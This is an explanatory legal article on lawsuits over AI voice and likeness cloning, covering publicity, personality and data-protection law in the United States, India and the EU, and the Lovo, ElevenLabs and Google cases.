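# Likeness and voice lawsuits and the duties of generative AI developers

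## The rights, the possible defendants and the stages of a case

Likeness and voice lawsuits are civil cases in which a person asks a court to stop an imitation of their face or voice, or to order someone to pay for it. Courts heard such cases long before generative AI, when people had to practise to imitate someone. Now almost anyone can make a digital replica, meaning a computer-made image, video or voice that people take for a particular real person. In April 2023 a song with synthetic vocals that passed for Drake and The Weeknd drew more than fifteen million views on social media. Neither artist knew of it before its release, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024). People imitated in this way are suing in India, the United States and the European Union, and often the hardest question is whom to sue.

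In an invented case, a man who sells barbecue sauce types a slogan into an AI audio tool and asks for it in the voice of a well-known singer. The tool returns thirty seconds of a voice clone, a synthetic voice built to sound like a particular person. He adds a picture of the bottle and posts the result on a video site, where two million people hear the cloned voice praise his sauce.

The sauce seller is the user. He chose the singer, wrote the words and decided to publish. The video site is the platform. It did not help make the advertisement, but it can take down the copy on its own site, though not copies elsewhere, and it probably knows whose account posted it. The company behind the audio tool is the developer. It decided which recordings to train on, whether the tool accepts a famous name as a prompt and whether anyone must show consent before cloning a voice, but it may never learn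 where the file went.

In real cases, the roles are often less clear-cut. One company may train the model and another sell the tool built on it. A developer, rather than a user, may choose the voice. One service can also combine roles. Baldocchi notes in *Defective by Design?* that the chatbot Grok edits pictures at a user's request and posts the results on the social network X.

### The right of publicity in the United States

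An American singer would turn first to the right of publicity, which is a state-law right to control commercial use of one's name, image, likeness or voice. Most states recognise it by statute, judge-made common law or both, but the details vary considerably. In 2024 the Copyright Office listed Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina among the states that recognised it in neither form.

California matters most here because so many performers and AI companies are there. Berman and Dubow (2011), in *Right of Publicity*, list four elements of the common law claim, none of which concerns what the defendant knew. The plaintiff must show that the defendant used her identity, that he did so to his advantage, "commercially or otherwise", that she did not consent, and that she was injured.

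The state also has a narrower statute, section 3344 of the California Civil Code. It applies to anyone who *knowingly* uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products, or to advertise or sell something. A successful plaintiff recovers the greater of her actual damages or $750, plus the profits from the use, and may also get punitive damages. The losing side, including a losing plaintiff, pays the winner's legal fees. The statute exempts news, public affairs and sports broadcasts, as well as political campaigns.

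The sauce advertisement would satisfy any commercial-use test, but a great many replicas would not. The Copyright Office cites 2023 research estimating that 98 percent of deepfake videos online were explicit, and a student who makes such a video of a classmate isn't selling anything. The classmate would have to look to privacy law. One privacy claim, false light, covers publicity that misrepresents a person in a way a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The defendant must have known the portrayal was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. New York, Texas and Florida are among the states that do not recognise this claim. Another claim, appropriation, covers using someone's identity for one's own benefit, but several states also limit it to commercial purposes.

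Federal law adds a claim for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the trademark statute. The plaintiff must prove that the use was commercial and that it is likely to confuse consumers about her connection with the product, but she does not have to prove intent.

### Two singers and their imitators

The leading American decision on imitated voices is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made a series of television commercials around hits of the 1970s. It wanted the original singers but in ten cases could not get them. Bette Midler's manager declined by telephone after confirming that the request was for a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been a backup singer for Midler for ten years, played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance"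 and told her to sound as much like it as she could. People who knew Midler's singing thought they were hearing Midler.

The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture, so her claim rested only on the voice. The trial judge compared the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief" but found no legal rule against it, and ruled for them without a trial.

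The Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that Midler could not rely on section 3344, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's and "likeness" in that statute means a visual image. But she could sue under the common law. The court had already protected a racing driver whom viewers could recognise only by the markings on his car, and it thought a voice far more personal than a car. It limited its rule to sellers who deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product, and said it was not condemning every imitation of a voice in advertising.

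That reading of section 3344 is hard to apply to AI cases, because a voice clone could count as either the singer's own "voice" or an imitation, like Hedwig's. *Midler* does not resolve this, so plaintiffs have good reason to plead both the statute and the common law.

Four years later the same court applied the rule in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992). Tom Waits refused on principle to do commercials. The agency Tracy-Locke recorded a Doritos radio advertisement with a musician who had spent ten years perfecting a Waits imitation. The agency's executive producer worried about the resemblance and had another singer record a safer version. Frito-Lay heard about the legal risk, accepted the agency's promise to cover any damages and chose the imitation. A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the misappropriation of his voice, and the Ninth Circuit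 upheld both sums. It struck out a further $100,000 for false endorsement because that award duplicated the other damages.

Anyone may copy a singer's style. The trial judge in *Waits* told the jury that reminding listeners of Waits was not enough, and that people familiar with his voice had to believe he was singing. Under *Waits*, a plaintiff need not be a superstar, since "widely known" is a matter of degree and lesser fame only lowers the damages. The punitive award rested on evidence that the companies knew about *Midler* and went ahead anyway. A developer whose staff discuss a resemblance before release would leave the same kind of evidence.

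In both appeals the defendants were the advertiser and its agency, who had set out to get the voice. Neither Hedwig nor Waits's imitator was a party. This complicates the analogy with AI. In the sauce case, the user is in Ford's position and the tool supplies the imitation, as Hedwig did. The court did not consider in either appeal what a company would owe if it supplied imitations of Midler to anyone who asked.

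### Why copyright protects the recording and not the voice

Copyright mostly does not protect a singer's voice. It covers original works "fixed" in a tangible form, such as a written song or a recording of it. A voice is the ability to make any number of recordings, and none of them contains it. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *Midler* that a voice "is not copyrightable." Congress also deliberately left imitators alone. The copyright in a sound recording does not stop another performer from making a new recording that sounds just like it. So if the sauce seller's tool generates new audio, the singer has no copyright claim over the sound of her voice in it. Any claim over copies of old recordings made to train the tool would belong to whoever owns the recordings, often a record label.

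The gap also helps plaintiffs. Federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to copyright claims under another name, and defendants regularly argue that voice claims do. This argument can succeed when the complaint is really about reuse of a recording, such as a sample taken from a song. It failed in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), in the broadcaster David Greene's suit against Google over an AI voice. Judge Charles Breyer found that Greene's claims concerned the product's output, a voice allegedly like his, and not the recordings that may have gone into it. Google had argued that *Midler* was different because a human did the imitating, but Breyer answered that the rule concerned imitation in general. He was deciding only which court should hear the case, not whether Google had imitated anyone.

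### Personality rights in India

Indian personality rights protect dignity and privacy as well as commercial value, and no single statute contains them. The Legal Quorum's *Case Summary* of a suit by the actor Anil Kapoor describes them as a bundle of rights based on the constitution, common law and intellectual property law. Article 21 of the Constitution guarantees life and personal liberty, which the Supreme Court reads as including privacy. The common law rule against passing off prohibits presenting one's goods as connected with someone else. The Copyright Act adds performers' rights, which let an actor or singer control recordings of a performance and object to distortions that harm their reputation. These rights cover actual performances, so they fit a doctored film clip better than a voice generated from a prompt alone.

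In *Titan Industries v. Ramkumar Jewellers* (2012), a dispute over a jeweller's billboard that showed a film-star couple, the Delhi High Court set out two elements that a claimant must prove. The claimant must have an enforceable right in the persona, and the public must be able to identify the person from the defendant's use. The claimant does not have to prove confusion, and neither element depends on the defendant's intent.

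Commercial use strengthens an Indian claim, but a claim can succeed without it. In *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India & Ors* (2023), the Delhi High Court barred misuse of the actor's name, image, voice and catchphrase, whether for commercial gain or to tarnish his reputation, as Film Information (2023) reported in *Court Gives Anil Kapoor Relief in Form of Restraint Order Against Misuse*. Claimants need not be performers. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Personality Rights in the Digital Age* (2026), a law firm's note, describes an April 2026 order for the businessman Sanjiv Goenka against AI-generated reels, many about his cricket team. The court accepted that free speech covers parody and caricature, but took the preliminary view that several of the posts had gone too far. The line between protected parody and misuse is probably the weakest point in Indian law, since judges have mostly drawn it at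 an early stage and often without hearing the person who made the disputed material.

### Personality, portrait and data protection rights in Europe

The European Union has no common right of publicity. Each member state has its own law on personality and portraits, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies.

German courts derive a general right of personality, which covers the voice, from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of the person. An older and more specific statute prohibits distributing or publicly displaying a person's portrait without consent, with exceptions for matters such as contemporary events. The plaintiff need not show commercial use, though courts consider it when they weigh the claim against the defendant's freedom of expression. A court need not find fault to order a defendant to stop or to pay the licence fee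 he saved, but damages require intent or negligence.

Under Dutch law, a person who did not commission a portrait of herself can oppose its publication if she has a reasonable interest in doing so. That interest may be her privacy, or money if she is famous enough to charge for her image.

Under the GDPR, a recognisable face or voice is personal data because it relates to an identifiable person, and anyone who decides why and how to process it needs a legal basis such as consent. The exemption for purely private use does not cover publishing to the world. To get compensation, a claimant must show a breach, some damage (which can include distress) and a link between the two, but need not show commercial use or intent. The regulation also applies to training, before any replica exists, so it can apply to a developer directly, regardless of who is to blame for what a user later made.

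### Answering for one's own act or for someone else's

Lawyers separate direct liability, for a wrong the defendant commits, from secondary liability, for helping or encouraging another person's wrong. The sauce seller is directly liable if anyone is. Which kind of liability might apply to the developer depends on how a court describes the facts. If generating the clone is itself a use of the singer's identity, the developer has arguably also used that identity, and for profit. If the developer only supplied a tool, the singer has to show secondary liability.

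The Copyright Office found that most state publicity statutes do not address secondary liability, so courts apply the ordinary test for aiding and abetting, which requires that the defendant knew of the unlawful act and substantially assisted it. Knowledge is hard to prove because a developer with millions of users can usually say that it did not know about a particular user's advertisement. Courts have also found intermediaries not liable when they acted as "mere conduits", including Amazon, which had displayed a book cover containing an unauthorised photograph. Section 3344 similarly exempts newspapers, broadcasters and other advertising media, unless their owners or employees knew that the use was unauthorised.

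Copyright law offers a comparison, though it does not control publicity claims. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided in March 2026 and summarised on SCOTUSblog, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for an internet provider whose customers had infringed copyrights. Under the ruling, a service provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. If judges in publicity cases follow that reasoning, the developer of a general-purpose audio model would be fairly safe, but a website that advertises celebrity voices would be at risk of liability.

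### The safe harbours

A safe harbour may block a claim that would otherwise succeed. It is a rule that shields a platform from liability for what others post, usually if the platform meets certain conditions. The American, Indian and European versions differ most in what happens once the singer complains.

The American rule is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. It says that no provider of an online service counts as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by another "information content provider", defined as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A platform can read the singer's letter of complaint, do nothing and remain protected. The American suits over Grok raise the separate, disputed question of whether the rule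 covers a model's own output.

Section 230 has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property", and federal appeals courts disagree about whether state publicity law qualifies. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit limited the exception to *federal* intellectual property. *Third Circuit Says Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Publicity Rights Claims* (Goldman, 2021) explains that the court did so because online services would otherwise face a patchwork of state laws. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), which concerned a Philadelphia newscaster's publicity claims, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held that a state law can pertain to intellectual property too. The singer's state-law claim against the video platform could therefore survive in Philadelphia but fail in Los Angeles.

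In India, Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 protects an intermediary from liability for third-party information that it hosts, provided that it observes due diligence and does not initiate the transmission, select who receives it, or select or modify its contents. The intermediary loses this protection if it conspired in, abetted, aided or induced the unlawful act. It also loses it if it gains "actual knowledge" of unlawful material, or receives a government notice about it, and fails to remove the material expeditiously. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" as knowledge of a court order. A letter from the singer would not be enough under that reading, which helps to explain why Indian celebrities go to court so early and name the platforms as parties. Newer rules on synthetic media add further duties, and Akira Nandan's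 case depends partly on them.

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for what a user stores on its service as long as it does not actually know of the illegal content or, in a claim for damages, of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act expeditiously to remove the content or block access. A notice from the singer can give the host that knowledge if it is precise enough for a diligent host to see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The Act imposes no general duty to monitor, and courts may order a host to end an infringement even when it owes no damages.

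All of these rules assume that the information came from somebody else. That is easy to show for a video site but much harder for a developer whose own system composed the audio. None of the drafters had such a system in mind when they wrote the American and Indian texts.

### What a ruling settles at each stage

A headline that a celebrity has "won" against AI may describe any of several quite different events.

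An interim injunction is a court order that binds a party until the court decides the case. To get one, the claimant must show a case that looks good at first sight (American courts ask for a likelihood of success), harm that money could not easily repair later, and a balance of hardship in her favour. The judge works from limited evidence and, if the order is ex parte, has not heard the other side. Goenka's order was ex parte. It also directed Google, Meta and X to take down posts and disclose basic subscriber details, as King Stubb & Kasiva report. This did not mean that any of the three had done wrong, since a court can order a platform to remove something simply because the platform is able to do it. Such orders still have real force, and they can remain in effect after everyone has lost interest in the lawsuit.

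In a motion to dismiss, the defendant argues that the claim fails even if every fact alleged in the complaint is true. In California's state courts, this is called a demurrer. If the judge refuses to dismiss, the plaintiff has established only that her legal theory is usable. She must still prove the facts, for example that the developer trained on her recordings. But the case now moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Access to those documents may be the most valuable thing a plaintiff wins if she can only guess what went into the model.

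After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no important fact is in dispute. *Midler* reached the appeals court at this stage, and the 1988 opinion held only that Midler had shown enough to go to trial. At trial, company officials conceded that Hedwig had been told to imitate her, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The award was $400,000, according to the University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity*.

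A final judgment decides whether the defendant is liable and what it owes. It binds the parties, and if an appeals court upholds it in a published opinion, lower courts in that court's territory must follow the reasoning. Reaching a final judgment can take years. Waits sued in November 1988 and won his verdict in 1990, and the appeals court ruled in August 1992. Many plaintiffs settle along the way, which leaves the question of who was responsible undecided.

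## Lehrman v. Lovo: a company that sold clones of two actors' voices

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice-over actors in New York, sued the AI company Lovo in May 2024 for selling clones of their voices. By their account, Lovo commissioned the recordings, then built, named and advertised the clones, so users didn't have to ask for either actor. Lovo's bankruptcy halted the case in May 2026, after one substantial ruling, on a motion to dismiss. In that ruling, *Opinion and Order* (2025), issued on 10 July, Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal district court in Manhattan assumed the actors' allegations were true, as a judge must on a motion to dismiss, and no court has found that Lovo did what they allege.

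### Two small jobs on Fiverr

On 29 October 2019 someone with the screen name "tomlsg" wrote to Sage about voice recordings on Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell their services. Sage asked what the recordings were for. tomlsg replied that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only, and so would "not require rights of any sort". She asked whether anyone would broadcast them, and tomlsg gave the same answer. Sage delivered the recordings and received $400. The actors say that tomlsg was Tom Lee, a co-founder of Lovo.

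In May 2020, "User25199087", whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as a Lovo employee, asked Lehrman for voice recordings. The customer wrote that they were for internal, academic research. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the scripts would be used only for that project and not reordered for another purpose, and the customer gave both assurances. Lehrman then delivered 104 recordings for $1,200, according to Pollock Cohen's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Sixth Cause of Action* (2025), a brief by the actors' law firm.

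Lovo sells subscriptions to Genny, a tool that reads a customer's script aloud in a synthetic voice. Lovo named Sage's clone "Sally Coleman" and Lehrman's "Kyle Snow". The actors say Kyle Snow was the default voice from 2021 to September 2023, and they estimate that customers may have used it in thousands of projects. In a 2020 pitch to investors, Lovo played Sage's real recording alongside her clone, then posted the pitch on YouTube.

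The actors found out on 11 July 2023, when they heard an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and recognised the synthetic narrator as Lehrman. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had cooperated on the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. In August the actors' lawyers told Lovo to stop. Lovo answered that it had made the two "fictitious characters" from the Fiverr recordings, but that its use was "fully permissioned". It also said that sales were negligible and that it had removed the voices anyway. The actors dispute that it removed them. Claims Journal (2024) reported that they are seeking at least $5 million for a proposed class of voice actors.

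If the complaint quotes Lovo's letter accurately, Lovo conceded in it whose recordings went into the clone, which is the hardest point to prove in most voice cases. The remaining dispute is mostly about permission and which laws apply.

### What the buyer of a voice recording gets

Fiverr's terms of service first give the buyer all rights, including the copyright, but the next paragraph sets different rules for voice-overs. A voice-over buyer gets "basic rights", which last forever and cover any purpose except commercials and other broadcast or internet advertising. Promoting a product requires a more expensive package, and radio, television or internet commercials require another. Lovo conceded it had bought neither package.

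Lovo argued that the basic rights covered training, and it might have been right if only the standard terms had applied. But Oetken held that the chat messages, which included the actors' questions, could themselves form contracts and plausibly narrowed the standard licence to academic research for Lehrman and to test scripts for Sage. A contract in New York requires an offer, acceptance, something given in exchange, mutual assent and an intention to be bound. The actors had named their conditions, Lovo's people had agreed to them, and the actors had been paid for their recordings.

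Lovo also relied on the Statute of Frauds, which requires a signed writing for a contract that nobody can complete within a year. A contract that permanently limits the use of a recording falls under this rule. Lovo argued that the messages omitted important terms and did not identify the parties. The judge found that the messages covered the recordings, the price and the restrictions, and that a screen name can serve as a signature if the sender means to be bound. The contract claims went forward, though whether the messages satisfy the statute will depend on the evidence.

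Tushnet's *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025) calls the case a reminder of the hazards of "not contracting properly with people you don't employ." Sellers face these hazards too, since an actor who had sent the same files without asking any questions would have a much weaker contract claim. A contract also binds only the people who made it, and the podcast's producers had promised Lehrman nothing.

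The actors also claimed fraud, but that claim failed. New York limits fraud damages to money actually lost, and Lovo had paid both actors. Also, breaking a promise that is part of a contract is a breach of contract rather than fraud, even if the person who made the promise never meant to keep it.

### Trademark: a voice as the product

A false association claim under the Lanham Act requires a distinctive mark and likely confusion. Lovo argued that a voice can never be a mark and that the actors were not celebrities. Oetken rejected both arguments but still dismissed the claim.

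A trademark tells buyers where a product comes from, but the judge thought Lehrman's and Sage's voices were mainly the product itself, since clients hire them to narrate scripts. He compared the case to an earlier one in which Babe Ruth's daughters sued over a calendar with photographs of the baseball player. They lost because the photographs showed what was in the calendar, not who had made it. The judge also worried that, under the actors' theory, Sage could sue a new actor who happened to sound like her, even if the newcomer never meant to imitate her.

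The reasoning has the awkward result that the more directly someone earns a living from the sound of her voice, the harder it is for her to claim it as a trademark.

The separate false advertising claim also failed. It required a false statement about a product's nature, characteristics, qualities or geographic origin, and Lovo had openly marketed the voices as clones. Lovo had also told customers that the voices came with all commercial rights. That may well have been false, but it concerned the licence rather than any quality of the voice.

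### Copyright in the recordings, the clones and the training

The copyright claims depended on what Lovo had copied. A plaintiff must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied original parts of the work.

Sage's claim over her own recording survived easily. Lovo appeared to concede that its 2020 presentations had included part of the recording, and the Fiverr licence did not cover promotion. She sued more than three years after that use, but the time limit for copyright claims runs from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it.

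The court permanently dismissed the claim over the clones, because copyright in a recording does not prohibit imitating it and the actors did not allege that Genny had reproduced the original recordings. It also dismissed the claim that Lovo had contributed to infringement by its customers, because customers had not infringed if no recording was copied.

Oetken dismissed the claim about training but let the actors amend it. They had alleged only that Lovo used the recordings to train Genny, without explaining what training is. He thought they might easily add that explanation from public information about AI.

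They filed a new complaint three weeks later. As Pollock Cohen describes it, Lovo first trained a general model on many recordings, including the actors'. It turned the recordings into spectrograms, which show how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time, and a neural network learned to match text to these patterns. Lovo then refined the output in one of two ways. In one, a second model classifies clips as human or synthetic, and the system adjusts the first model until the second classifies its output as human. In the other, the system adjusts its settings to make the training recordings as probable an output as possible. Lovo allegedly also built a separate network for each actor's voice. The actors say the whole process duplicated their recordings hundreds of thousands or even millions of times.

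The "either/or" in this account shows that the actors relied on public descriptions of the technology and did not know which method Lovo had used. Lovo attacked this basis for their account, arguing that neither the models in the complaint nor the blog posts behind it describe any copying of actual sounds, according to MLex's *Lovo moves to dismiss amended US infringement claims from voice actors* (2025). In its *Reply Memorandum of Law in support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Lovo called the actors' explanation a "word salad".

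Nobody listens to a spectrogram, so it is debatable whether making one copies the sounds. The actors compare it to converting an analogue recording to digital, which does not remove the copyright. If they are right, the next question is fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed copying. The actors say that Lovo copied for the same purpose the originals served, commercial voice recordings. Oetken left the fair use defence open in his July ruling and cited a California decision that training a language model on books was fair use. However, Kyle Snow competes for the same jobs as Lehrman, whereas a model trained on books does not usually replace one particular author. That difference probably helps the actors, but the court has not ruled on the new complaint.

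### New York's sections 50 and 51

The claim that matters most for other voice cases arises under the New York Civil Rights Law. Section 50 forbids using a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without that person's written consent, and section 51 lets the person sue. Oetken listed four elements, none of which concerns the defendant's intent: use of the voice, within New York, for advertising or trade, and without written consent. New York has no common law right of publicity like the one Midler used in California, and the statute displaced the actors' claims for unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition.

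Lovo's main argument was that the statute did not cover clones of living people's voices. New York had recently added section 50-f, which deals with digital replicas of dead performers. Lovo reasoned that because the legislature had to write a new section for dead performers, it must have left out living ones. This reading was reasonable, and HHR Art Law's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), written that January, also took the view that nothing in the statute prohibited digital replicas of living people's voices. It cited the Copyright Office's finding that many publicity laws are too narrow.

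Oetken read the history the other way. Shortly before the amendment, New York's highest court had held in *Lohan v. Take-Two* that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait" under the statute. He reasoned that the legislature added protection only for the dead because the living already had it. *Lohan* concerned images, but he saw no reason to treat voices differently, since the statute protects identity. He added that excluding clones would let companies take people's identities "without restraint" using a small snippet of audio. His reading is persuasive, but other judges do not have to follow a district court, and New York's highest court has the final say on what a New York statute means.

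Lovo's use of invented names did not defeat the claim. New York courts have often dismissed suits over fictional characters who merely share some traits with the plaintiff, but the judge wrote that Lovo had allegedly taken the whole voice, and that letting a made-up name excuse this would open a "massive" loophole. He found evidence that people could recognise the actors in statements from industry professionals and in Lovo's own boast that its clones were "practically indistinguishable" from the real voice. He also found that Lovo's New York subscribers were a sufficient link to the state, and that its advertisements, tutorials and subscription sales were enough to show use for advertising and trade. Lovo did not raise a free speech defence, so the ruling does not address whether one would succeed.

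It was less clear whether the actors had sued in time. A plaintiff must sue under section 51 within one year of first publication, even if they learn of it later. Lovo first published the clones well over a year before the actors sued. But a new publication starts a new one-year period, and Oetken thought that a tool that keeps producing new speech in someone's voice might keep republishing it. He allowed the claim to continue so that the actors could look for evidence. If his view holds, a developer cannot avoid a suit by waiting a year while it continues to sell the voice.

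### The promise of "full commercial rights"

Sections 349 and 350 of New York's General Business Law prohibit deceptive business practices and false advertising. A plaintiff must show conduct aimed at consumers, a materially misleading statement and a resulting injury. Lovo's statements to the actors on Fiverr did not count as conduct aimed at consumers because they were part of a private deal.

The actors' state-law deception claim was based on Lovo's promise that subscribers would have full commercial rights in everything they made with the tool. Oetken had already accepted the actors' reading of section 50, under which using the clones commercially without written consent is unlawful, so subscribers had paid for something worth less than Lovo promised. State law, unlike the Lanham Act, covers false statements about a licence. The actors were not customers, but a competitor who loses business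 through a deception may also sue, and Oetken let the claim proceed.

### Why the customers are not in the case

In the sauce example, the user chose the singer, so the singer had to argue that the developer shared the blame. Here, Lovo's own acts satisfy every element of section 51. It put Lehrman's voice in a commercial product, sold it in New York and advertised it, all before any subscriber used it. The actors do not have to show that Lovo knew about a customer's project or assisted it. The podcast matters as evidence of what the clone sounded like. The opinion does not mention Section 230, presumably because Lovo could not plausibly claim that someone else had supplied the Kyle Snow voice.

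Oetken wrote that Lovo's customers "could, like Lovo itself, be liable" under sections 50 and 51, and called it irrelevant that the actors had not sued them. A customer could meet all four elements even if they had picked the voice Kyle Snow from a menu, had never heard of Lehrman and had relied on Lovo's licence.

The reasoning is also limited to voices that the developer supplies. Lovo warned its customers against using cloned voices to imitate celebrities. If a customer ignores such a warning and clones a singer's voice, the customer has chosen the voice, and the ruling does not decide what duties the developer would then have.

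### What a seller of cloned voices would owe

No court has ordered Lovo to change anything, but the surviving claims imply fairly definite duties. A company that wants to sell someone's voice in New York would need written consent, and a general licence for a recording would be a risky substitute. The document should make clear to the actor that the company will build and sell a clone of their voice, and that strangers will be able to make it say new things. Consent to "research" covers only research. If the buyer conceals its identity with a screen name, a later claim that the actor agreed to all this will be hard to believe.

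The company would also need records of where each voice came from. The suit includes no claim over record-keeping itself, but without records a developer could not prove consent or answer a letter like the one Lovo received in August 2023. Lovo traced both clones to their recordings, but it has also advertised that Genny drew on thousands of voices, each of which may have come with its own limits. The company would have to keep the records for at least as long as it sells the voice, since new output may restart the time limit for suing.

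A company that sells voice clones has to do more than be honest with customers about the technology. Lovo's openness about selling clones helped it against the federal advertising claim but hurt it on whether the actors' voices were recognisable. Its trouble under state law came from the licence it offered customers. A seller would have to check that it holds the rights it offers, and pass on any limits the actor set.

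### Bankruptcy before an answer

The parties had until 5 May 2026 to finish exchanging evidence, according to *Judge Oetken*, a page on the AI lawsuit tracker Chat GPT Is Eating the World. A hearing on the new training claim was due on 16 June. On 27 May Lovo filed for liquidation under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), and the judge suspended the case the next day. The tracker's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) still listed the case on 31 August. There is no report of a certified class, a settlement or a trial.

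Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities estimate clearly doesn't include anything close to what the actors are asking for. If all the assets went to the proposed class, it would receive about 5 percent of $5 million. Even that is unlikely, because the court lists the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, which means there is little or no money for creditors, according to the Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy*.

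The automatic stay that follows a bankruptcy filing covers actions against Lovo and its property. It does not by itself protect Lovo's customers, who are now the more likely source of money. However, the one-year limit has probably expired for most of what they published before the date Lovo says it withdrew the voices, and suing thousands of small users would rarely be worth the cost.

### The narrators who sued ElevenLabs

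A similar case ended without any ruling on who was responsible. In August 2024 the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett sued ElevenLabs, another voice developer, in federal court in Delaware. Law360's *Vacker et al v. ElevenLabs, Inc* (2024) reported that they alleged two voices ElevenLabs offered to its customers, "Bella" and "Adam", were clones of their own. As in Lehrman, the developer was accused of offering the clones itself. Lehrman and Sage could point to broken promises, while the narrators' claims included breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works and removing ownership information, alongside misappropriation and violation of the right of publicity.

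They asked the court to stop ElevenLabs from distributing the voices. They also wanted the company to tell its users not to create "Bella", "Adam" or similar clones, according to *A Look Into the ElevenLabs Lawsuit* on The Voice Realm, a trade blog. That demand makes sense if users can rebuild a voice after the developer withdraws it.

The two sides settled after mediation in August 2025. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (2025) counted it as the first settlement among 48 copyright suits against AI companies. The *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) permanently ended all claims and left each side to pay its own costs. It does not mention any payment to the narrators or any instruction to users.

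## Greene v. Google: a product's default voice that resembles a broadcaster

David Greene, who hosted the NPR news programme *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade, sued Google and its parent company Alphabet in January 2026 over the voice of the male host in NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into podcasts. Greene recognised the voice as his own. Google says it comes from somebody else, whereas Lovo conceded whose recordings it had cloned. A federal judge sent the case back to a California state court in July. By late October a state judge had refused to dismiss it, but no court has decided whether Google imitated Greene.

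### A host called Charlie

In September 2024 Google added a feature called Audio Overviews to NotebookLM. A user uploads documents, clicks once and gets a lively conversation about them between two AI hosts, one with a male voice and one with a female voice. The same two hosts appear by default, so the user doesn't have to pick a voice.

That autumn, a former colleague emailed Greene to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google, adding that they were "probably the 148th person to ask this". Greene had never heard of NotebookLM, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

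In his *Complaint*, Greene (2026) alleges that the male host, whom he calls "Charlie", has his sound, tone, cadence and mannerisms. He cites a reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, who wrote in October 2024 that one of the voices "sounded eerily like" Greene. Another review he cites helps him less, because anyone may copy a style and its writer heard "the flow and cadence of your typical NPR explainer", which could describe dozens of presenters.

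Greene makes four claims, all under California law. The first two are for violating his right of publicity, one under section 3344 of the Civil Code and the other under the common law. He says Google used his voice to sell NotebookLM by making it the default, playing it in demonstrations and lending the same hosts to Spotify for its year-end listening summaries. The third claim is for unfair competition. He says Google spoke of training on "publicly available" material without disclosing that it had engineered the host to imitate him. In the fourth, for unjust enrichment, he seeks the profits.

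Greene also seeks statutory damages for every podcast that users generated, and he estimates that there are millions. At section 3344's minimum of $750 each, one million podcasts would come to $750 million if a court accepted that way of counting.

Google's spokesperson responded that the sound of the male voice is "based on a paid professional actor Google hired", as quoted in *Plaintiff David L. Greene's Motion to Remand* (Greene, 2026). Even if that is true, part of Greene's case could survive, because a speech model can learn how people talk from a huge number of recordings before anyone fits it to one actor's voice. Greene believes that his broadcasts were among the recordings used to train AudioLM, the Google speech model from which he says NotebookLM derives. So far, he is inferring this from his fame, the resemblance between the voices, and Google's ability to capture radio and podcasts.

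### What a score of 53 to 60 percent measures

Greene hired a voice-recognition company to compare Charlie with recordings of his programmes. It reported "a confidence of 53-60%" that Google had used his voice to train the software. On the company's scale, which runs from -100 to 100 percent, anything above 50 counts as relatively strong evidence that two samples come from the same speaker.

An exhibit to the complaint shows that the percentages come from four voice recognition models, each of which turns a recording into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The software computes the cosine similarity of two voiceprints by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the product of their lengths as vectors. For example, the voiceprints (3, 4) and (4, 3), which each have length 5, would score 24/25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means the vectors point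 in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are perpendicular.

A score of 0.6 measures how similar the voices are. It doesn't mean there is a 60 percent chance that the speaker is Greene, let alone that Google trained on his voice. Calculating a probability would require knowing how often different men with similar accents and deliveries score that high on the same models, and the company's email doesn't include that rate.

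The company did run a comparison that helps Greene. It tested Charlie against several other NPR hosts, and most of the scores were below 0.2. The highest, about 0.35, was for A. Martínez. Greene and Martínez scored about 0.34 against each other in one test. Charlie therefore scored closer to Greene than to any of the colleagues tested, and closer than Greene and Martínez did to each other, which is decent evidence of a resemblance.

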